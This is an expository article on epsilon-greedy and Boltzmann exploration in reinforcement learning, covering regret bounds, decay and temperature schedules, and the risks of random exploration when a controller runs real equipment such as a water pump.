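# Epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann exploration in reinforcement learning, and the risk of random exploration on physical systems

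## Why a learning controller must try actions it does not prefer

Epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann exploration are the two standard rules for choosing actions at random in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Under either rule, the program sometimes takes an action other than the one it currently estimates to be best, and so learns more about that action. In a video game, this loses a few points. Engineers also want to use reinforcement learning to run chemical reactors, water networks and cooling plants, where a random action moves real equipment.

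A reinforcement learning controller must try actions it does not prefer because its feedback measures only the worth of the action it took. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, call this evaluative feedback and distinguish it from instructive feedback, which gives the correct action. Most other machine learning uses instructive feedback, in the form of training examples that someone has labeled with the right answers. A reward of 7 for running a pump at medium speed does not show whether high speed would have earned 9, and without a good model of the pump, the only way to find out is to run it at high speed.

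### The parts of the problem

Suppose a controller sets the speed of a water pump every five minutes, and the pump fills a tank that supplies a small town. The controller is the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment, which control engineers call the plant. At each step the agent observes a state, which here consists of the tank level, the pressure at a few points in the network and the hour of the day. It then picks an action, which can be off, low, medium or high. Five minutes later it receives a reward, which is always a single number. The designer might compute the reward as the negative of the electricity cost, minus a penalty if the pressure fell too low. The agent's rule for acting, called its policy, gives the probability of each action in each state.

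The action is often a setpoint, a target value that a simpler, lower-level controller is meant to hold. In one example from Sutton and Barto, the agent chooses target temperatures and stirring rates for a bioreactor, and lower-level control systems drive the heaters and motors.

The usual mathematical model for this is the Markov decision process. It assumes a fixed probability p(s′, r | s, a) of arriving in state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s, and that nothing earlier than s and a affects that probability. Whether the second assumption holds depends on how the designer defines the state. If the town draws most of its water at seven in the evening and the state leaves out the hour, the same action at the same tank level can have different results at noon and in the evening, and the model no longer holds.

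*A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) sets up reactor control in almost the same form. The state consists of temperature and concentration, the actions adjust coolant flow or reactant feed, and the agent minimises a cost instead of maximising a reward. The paper also adds constraints, such as a requirement that the temperature stay below a critical value with high probability. A plain Markov decision process does not include such constraints as a separate component.

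Actions have delayed effects. Leaving the pump off at five o'clock saves electricity at once and may leave the tank low at seven. So the agent does not maximise the next reward alone. It maximises the expected return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. With five-minute steps and γ = 0.99, a penalty two hours away keeps nearly four-fifths of its weight. With γ = 0.9 it keeps less than a tenth, so the controller has little reason to fill the tank before the evening.

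The action value Q(s,a) is the agent's estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and following its policy afterwards. The greedy action is the one with the highest estimate in the current state. An agent exploits what it has learned when it takes the greedy action, and explores when it takes an action to gain information. It cannot do both with a single non-greedy action, and this conflict is called the exploration–exploitation trade-off.

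### Two ways to learn action values

The agent can start from arbitrary values and correct one of them after every step, moving the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards a target. Two widely used algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, differ only in the target:

Q-learning: Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,·) − Q(s,a) ]

SARSA: Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

In the first line, max Q(s′,·) is the highest action value in the next state. In the second, a′ is the action the agent takes there, whether exploratory or not. SARSA is named after the five items in its update: state, action, reward, state, action.

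Suppose the pump has just run at medium speed, the current estimate for that choice is −35, and the reward was −4. In the next state, the best action has an estimated value of −30, but the agent explores and picks one estimated at −50. Let α be 0.1 and γ be 0.9. The Q-learning target is −4 + 0.9 × (−30) = −31, so the estimate rises to −34.6. The SARSA target is −4 + 0.9 × (−50) = −49, so the estimate falls to −36.4. The targets differ because SARSA uses the value of the exploratory action instead of the value of the best one.

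Q-learning is off-policy because it learns the value of the greedy policy while the agent follows a different one. SARSA is on-policy because it learns the value of the policy the agent actually follows, including its random actions. The difference matters when a hazard lies one random step away from the most rewarding path.

The proofs that Q-learning and SARSA converge to the best policy both require the agent to keep updating every pair of state and action without limit. Sutton and Barto call this a minimal requirement, since any method guaranteed to find the best behaviour in the general case must meet it. The SARSA proof also requires the policy to become greedy in the limit. For the pump, updating every pair includes repeatedly trying high speed when the tank is already full and "off" when it is nearly empty, both of which an operator would forbid.

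### Regret and the greedy trap

Theorists usually study this trade-off in a simpler setting called the multi-armed bandit, after a slot machine with several levers. *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Neighborhood Selection in Local Search* (2026) describes it as the single-state case of reinforcement learning: the agent picks one of a fixed set of actions, or arms, receives a random reward, and faces the same choice again. The pump problem would be a bandit if the town's demand never changed and the tank returned to the same level every five minutes. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) traces the bandit problem to the statistician Herbert Robbins, who formulated it for the sequential design of experiments. A doctor choosing between treatments for one patient after another faces the same problem.

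Regret measures how well an agent handles a bandit. It is the reward lost, in expectation, by not having taken the best action from the start. Call the difference in mean reward between the best action and action i the gap, Δᵢ, and let Nᵢ be the number of times the agent takes action i in T rounds. Then

R_T = Σ Δᵢ E[Nᵢ]

where E denotes the expected value. An action with a gap of 0.8 that the agent takes 50 times adds 40 to the regret. If an agent goes on taking inferior actions at a constant rate, its regret grows linearly with T. If it takes them ever more rarely, regret grows more slowly than T and the average loss per round shrinks to nothing.

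An agent that always takes the greedy action can end up with linear regret after a single piece of bad luck. Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet (2021), in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, give an example with two arms that pay either 1 or 0, with means of 0.9 and 0.1. In pump terms, let the reward be 1 if the pressure stays within limits for the whole interval and 0 if it does not, and let medium speed succeed nine times in ten and low speed one time in ten. The controller tries each speed once:

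- With probability 0.1, medium speed fails on its first trial, perhaps because someone opened a fire hydrant.
- With probability 0.1, low speed succeeds on its first trial.
- With probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, both happen.

In that last case the average is 0 for medium speed and 1 for low speed, so the controller now runs the pump at low speed. Most of these trials fail, and the low-speed average drops to a half, a third, and eventually about 0.1. It never reaches 0, because the one early success stays in the record, so the controller never tries medium speed again. After 1,000 intervals, about three and a half days, the regret in such a run is close to 800. Averaged over all runs, including those without this accident, the accident alone adds at least 0.008 to the regret per interval for as long as the controller operates.

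Two arms so far apart make an easy case, which keeps the risk down to one per cent. Sutton and Barto ran a greedy learner on 2,000 bandit problems with ten arms each, drawing the mean rewards from a normal distribution with variance 1 and adding noise of the same variance to every reward. The learner found the best arm in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its first samples of the best arm were disappointing and it never went back. It earned about 1 per step, when the best possible was about 1.55. It improved slightly faster than the learners that explored for the first few steps, so a short trial would have favoured it.

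A greedy agent can get stuck on a worse action because it only collects data on the actions it takes. If it overrates an action, it takes it, sees poor rewards and lowers the estimate, but if it underrates one, it stops taking it and gets no new data to raise the estimate. Designers sometimes start all estimates far too high, so that even a greedy agent tries everything before it settles. Once the estimates have come down, though, the agent no longer explores, so if a pump wears or a town grows, it cannot notice that another pump speed has become better. The textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation* adds that where rewards are noisy, a good action can still get a low value by chance and fail to recover.

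Greedy learning does work in some settings. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) finds that a greedy learner performs well when there are many arms, because of what it calls free exploration. Jedor and colleagues explain that when many arms are nearly as good as the best, the learner soon finds one of them. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) establish exactly when a greedy learner avoids linear regret in problems whose reward structure it knows beforehand. Their condition concerns what the learner can identify from the rewards it sees, and where it holds, the problem is so easy that almost any algorithm succeeds. Greedy learning might therefore be enough for a controller with a hundred nearly equivalent setpoints, but it is not a safe choice for one with four pump speeds and no knowledge of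 how their rewards relate.

The value of exploring depends on how long the agent has left to use what it learns. Suppose an untried speed has a 10% chance of earning 0.2 more reward per step than the current one and a 90% chance of earning 0.5 less, and one trial is enough to tell which. The expected loss from the trial is 0.43. With 1,000 steps left, the chance of a lasting improvement is worth about 20, so the agent should try the new speed. With ten steps left, it is worth 0.18, so the agent should keep the current speed. Exploring is clearly better in the first case because the trial can lose at most 0.5. If the untried speed could burst a pipe, the possible loss would be larger, and the agent has no data from which to estimate it.

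### Exploring with and without a measure of uncertainty

Epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann exploration are both undirected, meaning they ignore how uncertain the agent is about each action. An epsilon-greedy agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value but, with a small probability ε, picks uniformly at random from all actions. A Boltzmann agent picks each action with a probability that rises with that action's estimated value. If two pump speeds have the same middling estimate, one from 500 trials and the other from 2, each rule is equally likely to pick either speed, although another trial of the first would teach the agent almost nothing.

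Upper confidence bound methods add an uncertainty bonus to each action's estimated value and take the action with the highest total, Q(a) + c √(ln t / N(a)). Here t is the current step, N(a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a, and c sets the strength of the bonus. With c = 2 and t = 502, the speed with 500 trials receives a bonus of about 0.2 and the speed with 2 trials a bonus of about 3.5. According to *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020), the regret of one such rule, UCB1, grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

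Thompson sampling achieves a similar result through random sampling. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the mean reward of each action, draws one value from each distribution, and takes the action with the highest draw. An action with few trials has a wide distribution, so it sometimes has the highest draw. As data accumulate, the distributions narrow and the agent stops choosing poor actions.

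On bandits, these methods usually waste fewer trials than undirected ones. But Sutton and Barto judged upper confidence bounds usually impractical for the full reinforcement learning problem, which has very many states and values that change as the agent learns. Epsilon-greedy needs only a random number generator and works unchanged with any set of discrete actions.

Reducing the number of exploratory trials does not necessarily make each trial safe. The upper confidence bound rule treats any untried action as the best available, so the agent takes every action at least once. An agent controlling a pump would therefore try even a speed that no operator has ever used, whatever their reason for avoiding it.

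### From the simulator to the plant

Researchers develop most of these methods in simulation, where a bad trial wastes only computing time. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a collection of test problems modelled on real systems, includes a simulated water network for a residential town, in which the agent runs the pumps and aims mainly to keep the network safe. The benchmark compares a learning agent with the network's default control rules, with rules that keep a single pump running, and with a policy that acts entirely at random. The random policy endangers no one because the town is simulated. Simulations can also restart after a failure. In a classic exercise, an agent learns to balance a pole on a moving cart, and the pole returns to vertical each time the agent fails.

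A plant cannot be reset between trials, and its data are expensive. Bloor and colleagues name the prohibitive cost of data as a significant obstacle to reinforcement learning in batch processes such as pharmaceutical manufacturing. In one approach they survey, the agent trains at length on an approximate model, then continues learning on the real process because the model never matches it exactly. That second stage can bring exploration back onto the equipment, and researchers in safe reinforcement learning try to keep exploration within limits while the agent is still learning. When a controller tries too low a pump speed on a real water network, the homes at the far end lose pressure during the trial, and any damage to the pump carries over into the next one.

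## Epsilon-greedy: the rule, its schedules and its cost

An epsilon-greedy agent explores at random, at a rate ε that its designer sets. At each step it does the following:

1. It draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. If the number is below ε, it picks one of the K available actions, each with probability 1/K.
3. Otherwise it takes the greedy action, breaking any tie at random.
4. It observes the reward and updates its estimate for the action it took.

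The draw in step 2 can land on the greedy action too, so the exact probabilities are

P(greedy action) = 1 − ε + ε/K

P(each other action) = ε/K

With four pump speeds and ε = 0.1, the controller runs the pump at the greedy speed with probability 0.925 and at each of the other speeds with probability 0.025. It departs from the greedy speed on 7.5% of steps, slightly less than ε.

*Lecture 10* (Brunskill, 2023), from a university course on reinforcement learning, illustrates the rule with an invented medical problem. Surgery heals a broken toe 95% of the time, taping it to the next toe 90%, and doing nothing 10%. The agent tries each treatment once, and only the untreated toe fails to heal. Surgery and taping now tie for best, so with ε = 0.1 the next patient gets each of them with probability 0.483 and no treatment with probability 0.033. If ε stays fixed, one patient in thirty still goes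 untreated after ten thousand patients, although the results have long shown that doing nothing rarely works.

### What a constant ε costs

Suppose the agent has learned enough to rank the best action first. Its greedy steps then lose nothing, and all further regret comes from the random draws. A uniform draw loses, on average, the mean of the K gaps, and the agent makes such a draw with probability ε. The expected loss per step is therefore

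(ε/K) Σ Δᵢ

The reinforcement learning lecture notes *Exploration* give the same limit. No term in the expression shrinks with time, so regret grows linearly however much the agent has learned.

Take three actions with mean rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and run the agent for 10,000 steps with ε = 0.1. It makes about 1,000 random draws, a third of them on each action:

| Mean reward | Gap | Expected random draws | Expected loss |
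|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 333 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 333 | 33 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 333 | 133 |

The agent loses about 167 units of reward from the random draws alone, and more from any greedy steps it takes while its ranking of the actions is still wrong. Four-fifths of the 167 comes from the worst action. A few dozen trials would be enough to show that this action is poor, but the random draws don't use the estimates, so they keep selecting it as often as any other.

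Lowering ε to 0.01 reduces the loss from random draws to about 17 but slows learning. Suppose rewards are either 0 or 1, and after some bad luck the agent ranks the 0.6 action second. Only random draws can correct the mistake, and in 10,000 steps that action gets about 33 of them. An average over 33 trials is typically off by about 0.09, nearly the 0.1 gap between the two best actions. With ε = 0.1, the action gets about 333 trials, and the typical error falls to about 0.03.

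### Letting ε decay

The obvious remedy is to explore a lot at first and less as the estimates improve. But Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that any rule that performs well across a whole family of bandit problems must keep trying each inferior action, with the number of tries growing at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Regret under such a rule can therefore grow no slower than logarithmically.

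Epsilon-greedy reaches that rate if ε falls in proportion to 1/t, as Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved for rewards between 0 and 1. Their schedule is

εₜ = min(1, cK / (d²t))

where t is the current step, c is a constant that the designer chooses, and d is a positive number no larger than the gap between the best action and the second best. The agent acts entirely at random until step cK/d², and from then on ε shrinks in inverse proportion to time.

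The proof covers the two ways the agent can pick a particular inferior action at step t. The first is a random draw, which has probability εₜ/K = c/(d²t). The sum of 1/t over n steps is roughly ln n, so random draws cause only logarithmic regret. The second is a greedy step taken when the inferior action's observed average is higher than the best action's. The chance of this error falls exponentially with the number of times each action has been tried, and by step t the random draws have made that number grow like (c/d²) ln t. The chance therefore falls as a power of t, and if c is greater than 5, it falls fast enough that mistaken greedy steps become rarer than random draws.

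This result limits the expected loss at each step, whereas the theorem that Auer and colleagues prove for the upper confidence bound rule UCB1 limits only the total. But UCB1 needs no prior knowledge of the gap between the two best actions. With epsilon-greedy, the designer has to supply d before the agent has tried anything, although the gap is one of the things the agent is supposed to learn. If d exceeds the true gap, the guarantee no longer holds, and the agent may stop exploring too early. If d is far below it, the agent wastes time on random actions.

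The three-action example shows how much d matters. With d = 0.1 and c = 6, the agent acts at random for the first 1,800 steps, and ε is still 0.18 at step 10,000. By then it has lost about 814 units to random draws, nearly five times as much as with a constant ε of 0.1. The decaying schedule's total loss becomes smaller than the constant schedule's only after about 88,000 steps. After a million steps, it has lost about 2,200 units, compared with 16,700 for the constant schedule. If a cautious designer sets d to 0.01 instead, the random phase lasts 180,000 steps, or about 20 months for a pump controller that acts every five minutes.

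A smaller c often works better than the theorem suggests, so Auer and colleagues also tested the schedule on seven bandit problems with two or ten actions. They ran each problem for 100,000 plays and averaged the results over 100 runs. They set d to the true gap and searched for a good c on each problem separately. With this tuning, epsilon-greedy almost always did best. The main exceptions were two of the ten-action problems, where uniform exploration tried the nine inferior actions too often. No single value of c worked reasonably well on all seven problems, and on most of them performance dropped quickly when c was wrong. UCB1-Tuned, a version of UCB1 that also accounts for how much the rewards vary, did about as well in most cases without this search. The comparison favors epsilon-greedy, because a designer facing a new problem knows neither the gap nor the best c.

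A designer who has no idea of the gap can set ε from the planned length of the run. *Exploration* includes a short proof that this gives regret of order T^(2/3). Over T steps, the random draws lose at most about εT. By step t they have given each action about εt/K trials, which leaves errors of about √(K/(εt)) in the averages, and a greedy step loses about as much as those errors. Summed over the run, the greedy steps lose about √(KT/ε). A larger ε raises the cost of the random draws and lowers the cost of the greedy mistakes. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the two are equal at

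ε = (K/T)^(1/3)

and the total regret is then of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3).

This ε stays constant within a run, but a designer chooses a smaller value for a longer run. With three actions, it is about 0.067 for 10,000 steps and 0.014 for a million. Making the run 1,000 times as long cuts the average loss per step by a factor of about 10. For upper confidence bound methods, the corresponding guarantee is of order √(KT), so the same increase in length cuts their average loss by a factor of about 30.

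### Exploring for ever while becoming greedy

These bounds apply to bandits. For problems with many states, a more modest question is whether the agent's behaviour ever becomes the best possible. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, answered it for SARSA, the algorithm that learns the value of the agent's actual behaviour. They require the agent's way of choosing actions to meet two conditions:

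- In every state that the agent visits infinitely often, it takes every action infinitely often.
- In the limit, it takes the greedy action with probability 1.

An exploration rule is GLIE, or "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", if it never stops exploring but becomes greedy in the limit. Epsilon-greedy with a constant ε doesn't qualify because it never becomes fully greedy, and neither does a purely greedy rule, because it doesn't explore.

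The schedule ε = c/n(s), where n(s) counts the agent's visits to state s and c lies between 0 and 1, satisfies both conditions. Since ε falls to zero, the agent becomes greedy in the limit. On its i-th visit to a state, it takes any given action with probability at least c/(iK). Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, an extension of the Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that the agent takes that action infinitely often. A faster decay can break this argument. With ε = c/n(s)², the expected number of random draws in a state stays below two, however long the agent runs.

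Under a GLIE rule, SARSA's action values and behaviour converge to the optimal values and an optimal policy. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a separate table entry for each pair, a route from every state to every other, rewards of finite variance, and a learning rate α that shrinks at a suitable speed. Of the two GLIE conditions, Q-learning's action values need only the first to converge, so they do so even under purely random behaviour. Under a GLIE rule, the agent also eventually acts greedily on these values.

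The theorem puts no bound on how long convergence takes. With c = 0.9, the agent makes about 7 random draws in its first 1,000 visits to a state and about 13 in its first million. A pump controller with four speeds would try each speed at random fewer than twice in those first 1,000 visits. The bandit schedule in the three-action example also decays as 1/t, yet it produces about 4,900 random draws in 10,000 steps. Convergence in the limit requires far less exploration than low regret does, and an agent that explores only enough to converge can keep choosing the wrong action for a very long time.

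SARSA also converges when ε is constant, but to the best policy for an agent that always explores at that rate. Singh and colleagues give an example with three states, in which one choice leads to a state where a low-reward action is available. If the agent never explores, that choice is better, worth 75.8 against 74.9 for the alternative. If half of its actions are exploratory, the choice is slightly worse, at 58.6 against 58.8, because the agent sometimes takes the low-reward action by chance. A SARSA agent that explores at this rate learns to avoid the choice, but a Q-learning agent does not, because it is off-policy.

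Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof needs the learning rate to fall to zero, so in the limit the agent keeps making random draws but no longer learns from them.

### Schedules for deep Q-networks, and rates that adapt

A deep Q-network replaces the table of action values with a neural network, which can handle far more states than a table can. The convergence proofs for tables do not cover it, and designers mostly choose the schedule for ε by convention and trial and error. *Exploration* describes the usual practice. The agent first takes only random actions for a warm-up period, which fills its memory with varied data. After that, ε falls gradually from a high value such as 1.0 to a low one such as 0.05.

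Because ε stops decaying at 0.05, the agent never becomes fully greedy, and in theory its regret grows linearly. Designers accept this because a network's estimates keep shifting as it trains and the environment may change. Singh and colleagues describe the same trade-off in tabular learning, where persistent exploration keeps the agent able to adapt but prevents its behaviour from settling on the optimum.

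If ε falls linearly from 1.0 to 0.05 over 100,000 steps, the agent chooses an action at random about 52,500 times. Those 100,000 steps may take minutes in a fast simulator. A pump controller with five-minute steps would need almost a year, and every random choice would act on a real pump.

A schedule tied to the clock also lowers ε whether or not the agent has learned anything. Michel Tokic proposed an alternative in 2010 called value-difference based exploration, or VDBE, which ties ε to the agent's learning error. Each state has its own exploration rate, which the agent updates as a moving average:

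ε(s) ← (1 − w) ε(s) + w f

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. f is near 0 if the latest update barely changed the action value, and approaches 1 if the change was large. Suppose w is 0.25 and ε is 0.4 in some state. If the agent's predictions there are now accurate, ε falls to 0.3 after one visit and to about 0.02 after ten. If the pump later wears and the rewards change, the prediction errors grow and ε rises again without the designer resetting it.

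The learning error is an imperfect guide to what the agent still has to learn, though. It comes only from actions the agent has taken, so if the agent keeps taking a mediocre action with a predictable reward, the errors vanish and ε falls, although a better action may have had only one unlucky trial. Noisy rewards can also keep ε high in a state the agent already knows well. The designer therefore also has to tune the scale that determines which changes f treats as large.

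*Action Selection Methods in a Robotic Reinforcement Learning Scenario* compares several rules on a household robot task rather than a bandit problem. Under both Q-learning and SARSA, the agent collected the most reward, and did so fastest, with a variant called VDBE-Softmax, which adapts ε in the same way but chooses exploratory actions by Boltzmann exploration instead of uniformly. The result is for a single task, and the advantage may come as much from the Boltzmann draws as from the adaptive ε.

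### Optimizing the rate for batches of users

Companies that recommend films cannot update their models after every recommendation. Thousands of users arrive in a day, the model is updated overnight, and a new title may matter for only a week or two. Che and McInerney (2025), in *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration*, calculate an exploration rate for each batch of users between updates. In their model, a fraction ε of each batch sees a random item and everyone else sees the item with the highest predicted rating.

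The planner starts with a probability distribution over how users will respond to the new items. For any proposed sequence of exploration rates, it calculates how much the random trials would narrow this distribution, and so how good the later recommendations would be. This gives the expected regret as a smooth function of the rates, so the planner can use gradient descent, a standard optimization method, to search for a sequence with low expected regret. In the adaptive version, the planner repeats the calculation after every batch, using the data so far, and applies only the next rate. Control engineers call this approach model predictive control and use it in chemical plants.

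To test the method, Che and McInerney fitted a model to film ratings from MovieLens and Netflix and used it to generate simulated users. They varied the number of items (5, 10 or 15), the total number of users (500 or 5,000) and the pattern of arrivals. This gave 36 settings, with 1,000 simulated problems in each.

The adaptive schedule had lower regret than a batched form of Thompson sampling in all 36 settings. With five items and 5,000 MovieLens users arriving in a spike, its average regret was 0.056, against 0.258 for Thompson sampling. A constant ε, even with the best of five values chosen in hindsight for each problem, beat Thompson sampling in only 23 settings, and its regret in the spike example was 0.157. Most of the adaptive schedule's benefit thus came from the timing of its exploration.

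A very simple rule sometimes did just as well. In the same spike example, showing random items to the whole first batch and never exploring again gave a regret of 0.057. That rule fails if the first batch is too small to learn from. With ten items and 500 MovieLens users in growing batches, its regret was 0.625, against 0.320 for the adaptive schedule. The adaptive schedule was not always the best of the uniform methods either. With 15 items and 5,000 Netflix users in growing batches, its regret was 0.157, against 0.104 for a longer exploration phase at the start, although the researchers had tuned the length of that phase in hindsight.

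Thompson sampling performed worse because it explored too much. It doesn't account for how little time remains, so it keeps reducing its uncertainty when few users are left to benefit. Che and McInerney found that its disadvantage shrank over longer runs with steady arrivals. Their result therefore supports planning uniform exploration carefully when time is short and feedback comes in batches, but it doesn't weaken the long-run case for Thompson sampling. All the users were also simulated, and the simulator used the same assumption as the planner, that ratings depend linearly on a user's known tastes.

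### Why designers still use it

Linear regret matters less in a short run than the theory might suggest. In *Algorithms for the multi-armed bandit problem*, Kuleshov and Precup (2014) compared six rules over 1,000 turns on problems with 2 to 50 actions and three levels of noise, tuning each rule separately for each problem. Epsilon-greedy with a constant ε and Boltzmann exploration with a constant temperature beat the rules with better theoretical guarantees on almost all of the problems. The exceptions were problems with noisy rewards and at most ten actions, where UCB1-Tuned did best. The study has the same weakness as the tests by Auer and colleagues, because the rules cannot be tuned in advance for a new problem. A badly chosen parameter raised regret by about 20% on average, and in several cases by much more.

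Where one action is clearly better than the rest, the choice of exploration rule makes little difference. Kuleshov and Precup also re-ran in simulation a clinical trial of two treatments for opioid addiction, which had success rates of 77% and 22% among in-patients. Out of 360 patients, plain randomization treated 154 successfully, epsilon-greedy 236 and UCB1-Tuned 241. Almost all of the gain over randomization came from using either rule to shift patients towards the better treatment.

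The rule also fits easily into existing software. A recommendation company can show a random item to 5% of its users and use its existing prediction model for the other 95%, however opaque that model is. Thompson sampling needs a model with uncertainty estimates, and many large models provide no reliable ones. According to Che and McInerney, production systems often stay with uniform exploration because of this compatibility and engineering constraints.

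Random draws also help the company estimate from its records how a different policy would have performed. It knows the exact probability with which it showed each item, so it can give more weight to outcomes from items it was unlikely to show. A purely greedy system has no records for the items it never shows. Some companies keep ε above a fixed minimum for this reason, even when exploring less could earn them more in the short term.

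Epsilon-greedy also works in problems with many states, though often slowly. Technion's *Efficient Exploration*, another set of lecture notes, attributes the slowness to local exploration, which is common to all undirected methods. These methods randomize over the actions in the current state without steering the agent towards unvisited parts of the problem, so the agent may not reach a reward that comes only after a long run of correct actions.

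## Boltzmann exploration: choosing by estimated value

Under Boltzmann exploration, also known as softmax exploration, an agent in state s takes action a with probability

p(a) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/τ)

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The temperature τ is a positive number that the designer sets. For any two actions, the ratio of the probabilities is

p(a)/p(b) = exp((Q(s,a) − Q(s,b))/τ)

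so only the difference between their values matters, measured in units of τ. An action whose value is one τ below the best is 2.7 times less likely than the best, and one that is five τ below is about 150 times less likely. At a very high temperature all the ratios are close to 1, and the agent chooses almost uniformly. As the temperature approaches zero, the agent becomes greedy. Many papers use the inverse temperature β = 1/τ, which is large when the agent is nearly greedy.

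### Known and unknown hazards

Suppose a pump controller has four actions with values 10, 9, 5 and −100, the last because that speed damages the pump. If the agent has already learned these values, the two rules choose as follows:

| Action value | Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | Boltzmann, τ = 1 | Boltzmann, τ = 10 | Boltzmann, τ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92.5% | 72.7% | 39.8% | 30.5% |
| 9 | 2.5% | 26.8% | 36.0% | 30.2% |
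| 5 | 2.5% | 0.5% | 24.2% | 29.1% |
| −100 | 2.5% | almost 0 | 0.0007% | 10.2% |
| Average value of the action taken | 7.1 | 9.7 | 8.4 | −2.9 |

At τ = 10, the Boltzmann agent takes a non-greedy action on six steps in ten, eight times as often as the epsilon-greedy agent. It still does better on average, because when it explores, it nearly always chooses one of the two harmless alternatives. With five-minute steps, it would run the pump at the damaging speed about once in 17 months, compared with about once every three hours for the epsilon-greedy agent.

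This protection depends entirely on the estimate of −100. Boltzmann exploration has no way to avoid a bad action until the agent's estimate of its value is low. If the agent has never tried the damaging speed and its estimate for that speed is still at an initial value of 0, the Boltzmann agent at τ = 10 picks it with probability 0.128, five times the epsilon-greedy figure. The first damaging run then comes after about 40 minutes on average.

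One bad experience may not be enough to correct the estimate, either. With a learning rate α of 0.1, a single outcome of −100 moves the estimate only from 0 to −10, and the probability of choosing the damaging speed falls only to about 5%. The agent would run the pump at that speed about six times in the first 800 steps before it began to choose it only rarely. Epsilon-greedy would do so about 20 times in the same period, so Boltzmann exploration leads to fewer damaging runs over time, but that doesn't help if the first one breaks the pump.

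The effect of the initial value also depends on the other actions' values. When rewards are negative costs, as in many control problems, an initial value of 0 can make an untried action look like the best one. If the three familiar speeds have values of −30, −31 and −35, the agent at τ = 10 takes the untried speed 89% of the time. An epsilon-greedy agent would also usually choose that speed, because it has the highest estimate. A designer could start the estimate at −100, but would need to suspect already that the speed is dangerous.

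### The scale of rewards

Epsilon-greedy uses only the ranking of the actions, so changing the units of the reward doesn't affect its behaviour, but it does affect Boltzmann exploration. If the designer multiplies every reward by 10 and keeps τ at 10, the probabilities change from those in the τ = 10 column of the table to those in the τ = 1 column. Adding a constant to all four values doesn't change the probabilities.

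A temperature that suits one state may also not suit another. At night, the pump speeds might differ by only a few cents in electricity cost, while just before the evening peak a wrong choice might lead to a large pressure penalty. If the temperature is low enough for the agent to favor the better speeds at night, the agent becomes almost greedy in the evening. Raising it enough to allow exploration in the evening makes the night choices almost random.

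One remedy is to divide by the spread of the values in each state. The lecture notes from Technion give a schedule of this kind from the convergence proof by Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues:

β(s) = ln n(s) / C(s)

Here n(s) counts the visits to state s, and C(s) is at least the largest difference between any two action values there. This keeps the probability of every action above 1/(K n(s)), so exploration never stops and the rule is GLIE.

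But a single disastrous action can keep the temperature high for a long time. In the four-action example the spread is 110, so τ is still about 8 after a million visits. The agent then takes the best action only 41% of the time, because at that temperature actions with values of 10 and 9 have similar probabilities.

### How fast to cool

A constant temperature causes linear regret for the same reason as a constant ε. If two actions differ by 0.1 in mean reward and τ = 0.1, an agent that knows both means exactly still takes the worse action 27% of the time, for as long as it runs. The designer therefore has to lower the temperature over time, and *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) works out how fast it can be lowered in a bandit problem.

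They first found a minimum speed. With two actions a gap Δ apart and both means known, the probability of the worse action is 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)). Regret grows only logarithmically if this probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, and for that β must grow at least as fast as

ln(tΔ²)/Δ

For a gap of 0.1, this gives a β of about 46 at step 10,000, or a temperature of about 0.02. If the gap were 0.01, β would eventually have to grow ten times as fast.

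Cooling this quickly is risky when the agent doesn't know the means. In the example that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues use, one action always pays 0.5. The other is better on average but pays either 1 or 0, with a probability of 0.5 + Δ of paying 1. Let Δ be 0.1, and let β grow as 4 ln t:

1. The agent tries each action once. The better action pays 0 with probability 0.4.
2. Its average is now 0, against 0.5 for the other action. At step t the agent tries it again with probability 1/(1 + exp(β/2)), which equals 1/(1 + t²).
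3. These probabilities shrink so fast that their sum over all later steps is only about 0.38. With probability 0.68, the agent never tries the better action again.

The agent therefore takes the worse action forever in at least 27% of runs, and its regret grows linearly. The proof holds for any β that grows as c ln t with c greater than 2.

The two requirements conflict. In this example Δ is below 0.5, so the speed needed to stop wasting trials, about (ln t)/Δ, is faster than 2 ln t. Waiting for a fixed number of steps before cooling makes getting stuck less likely but cannot rule it out, because the better action might also give a reward of 0 on every trial during the wait. As with the greedy rule, even a small chance of this produces linear regret.

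Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove less than they claim when they describe the result as a failure of every monotone schedule, meaning any in which β never falls. They also give a schedule with logarithmic regret, which holds β at 1 for 16eK ln T/Δ² rounds and then jumps to ln(tΔ²)/Δ. They call it nonmonotone, but as printed its β never falls. The difficulty with this schedule is that the designer must know both the gap Δ and the length of the run T.

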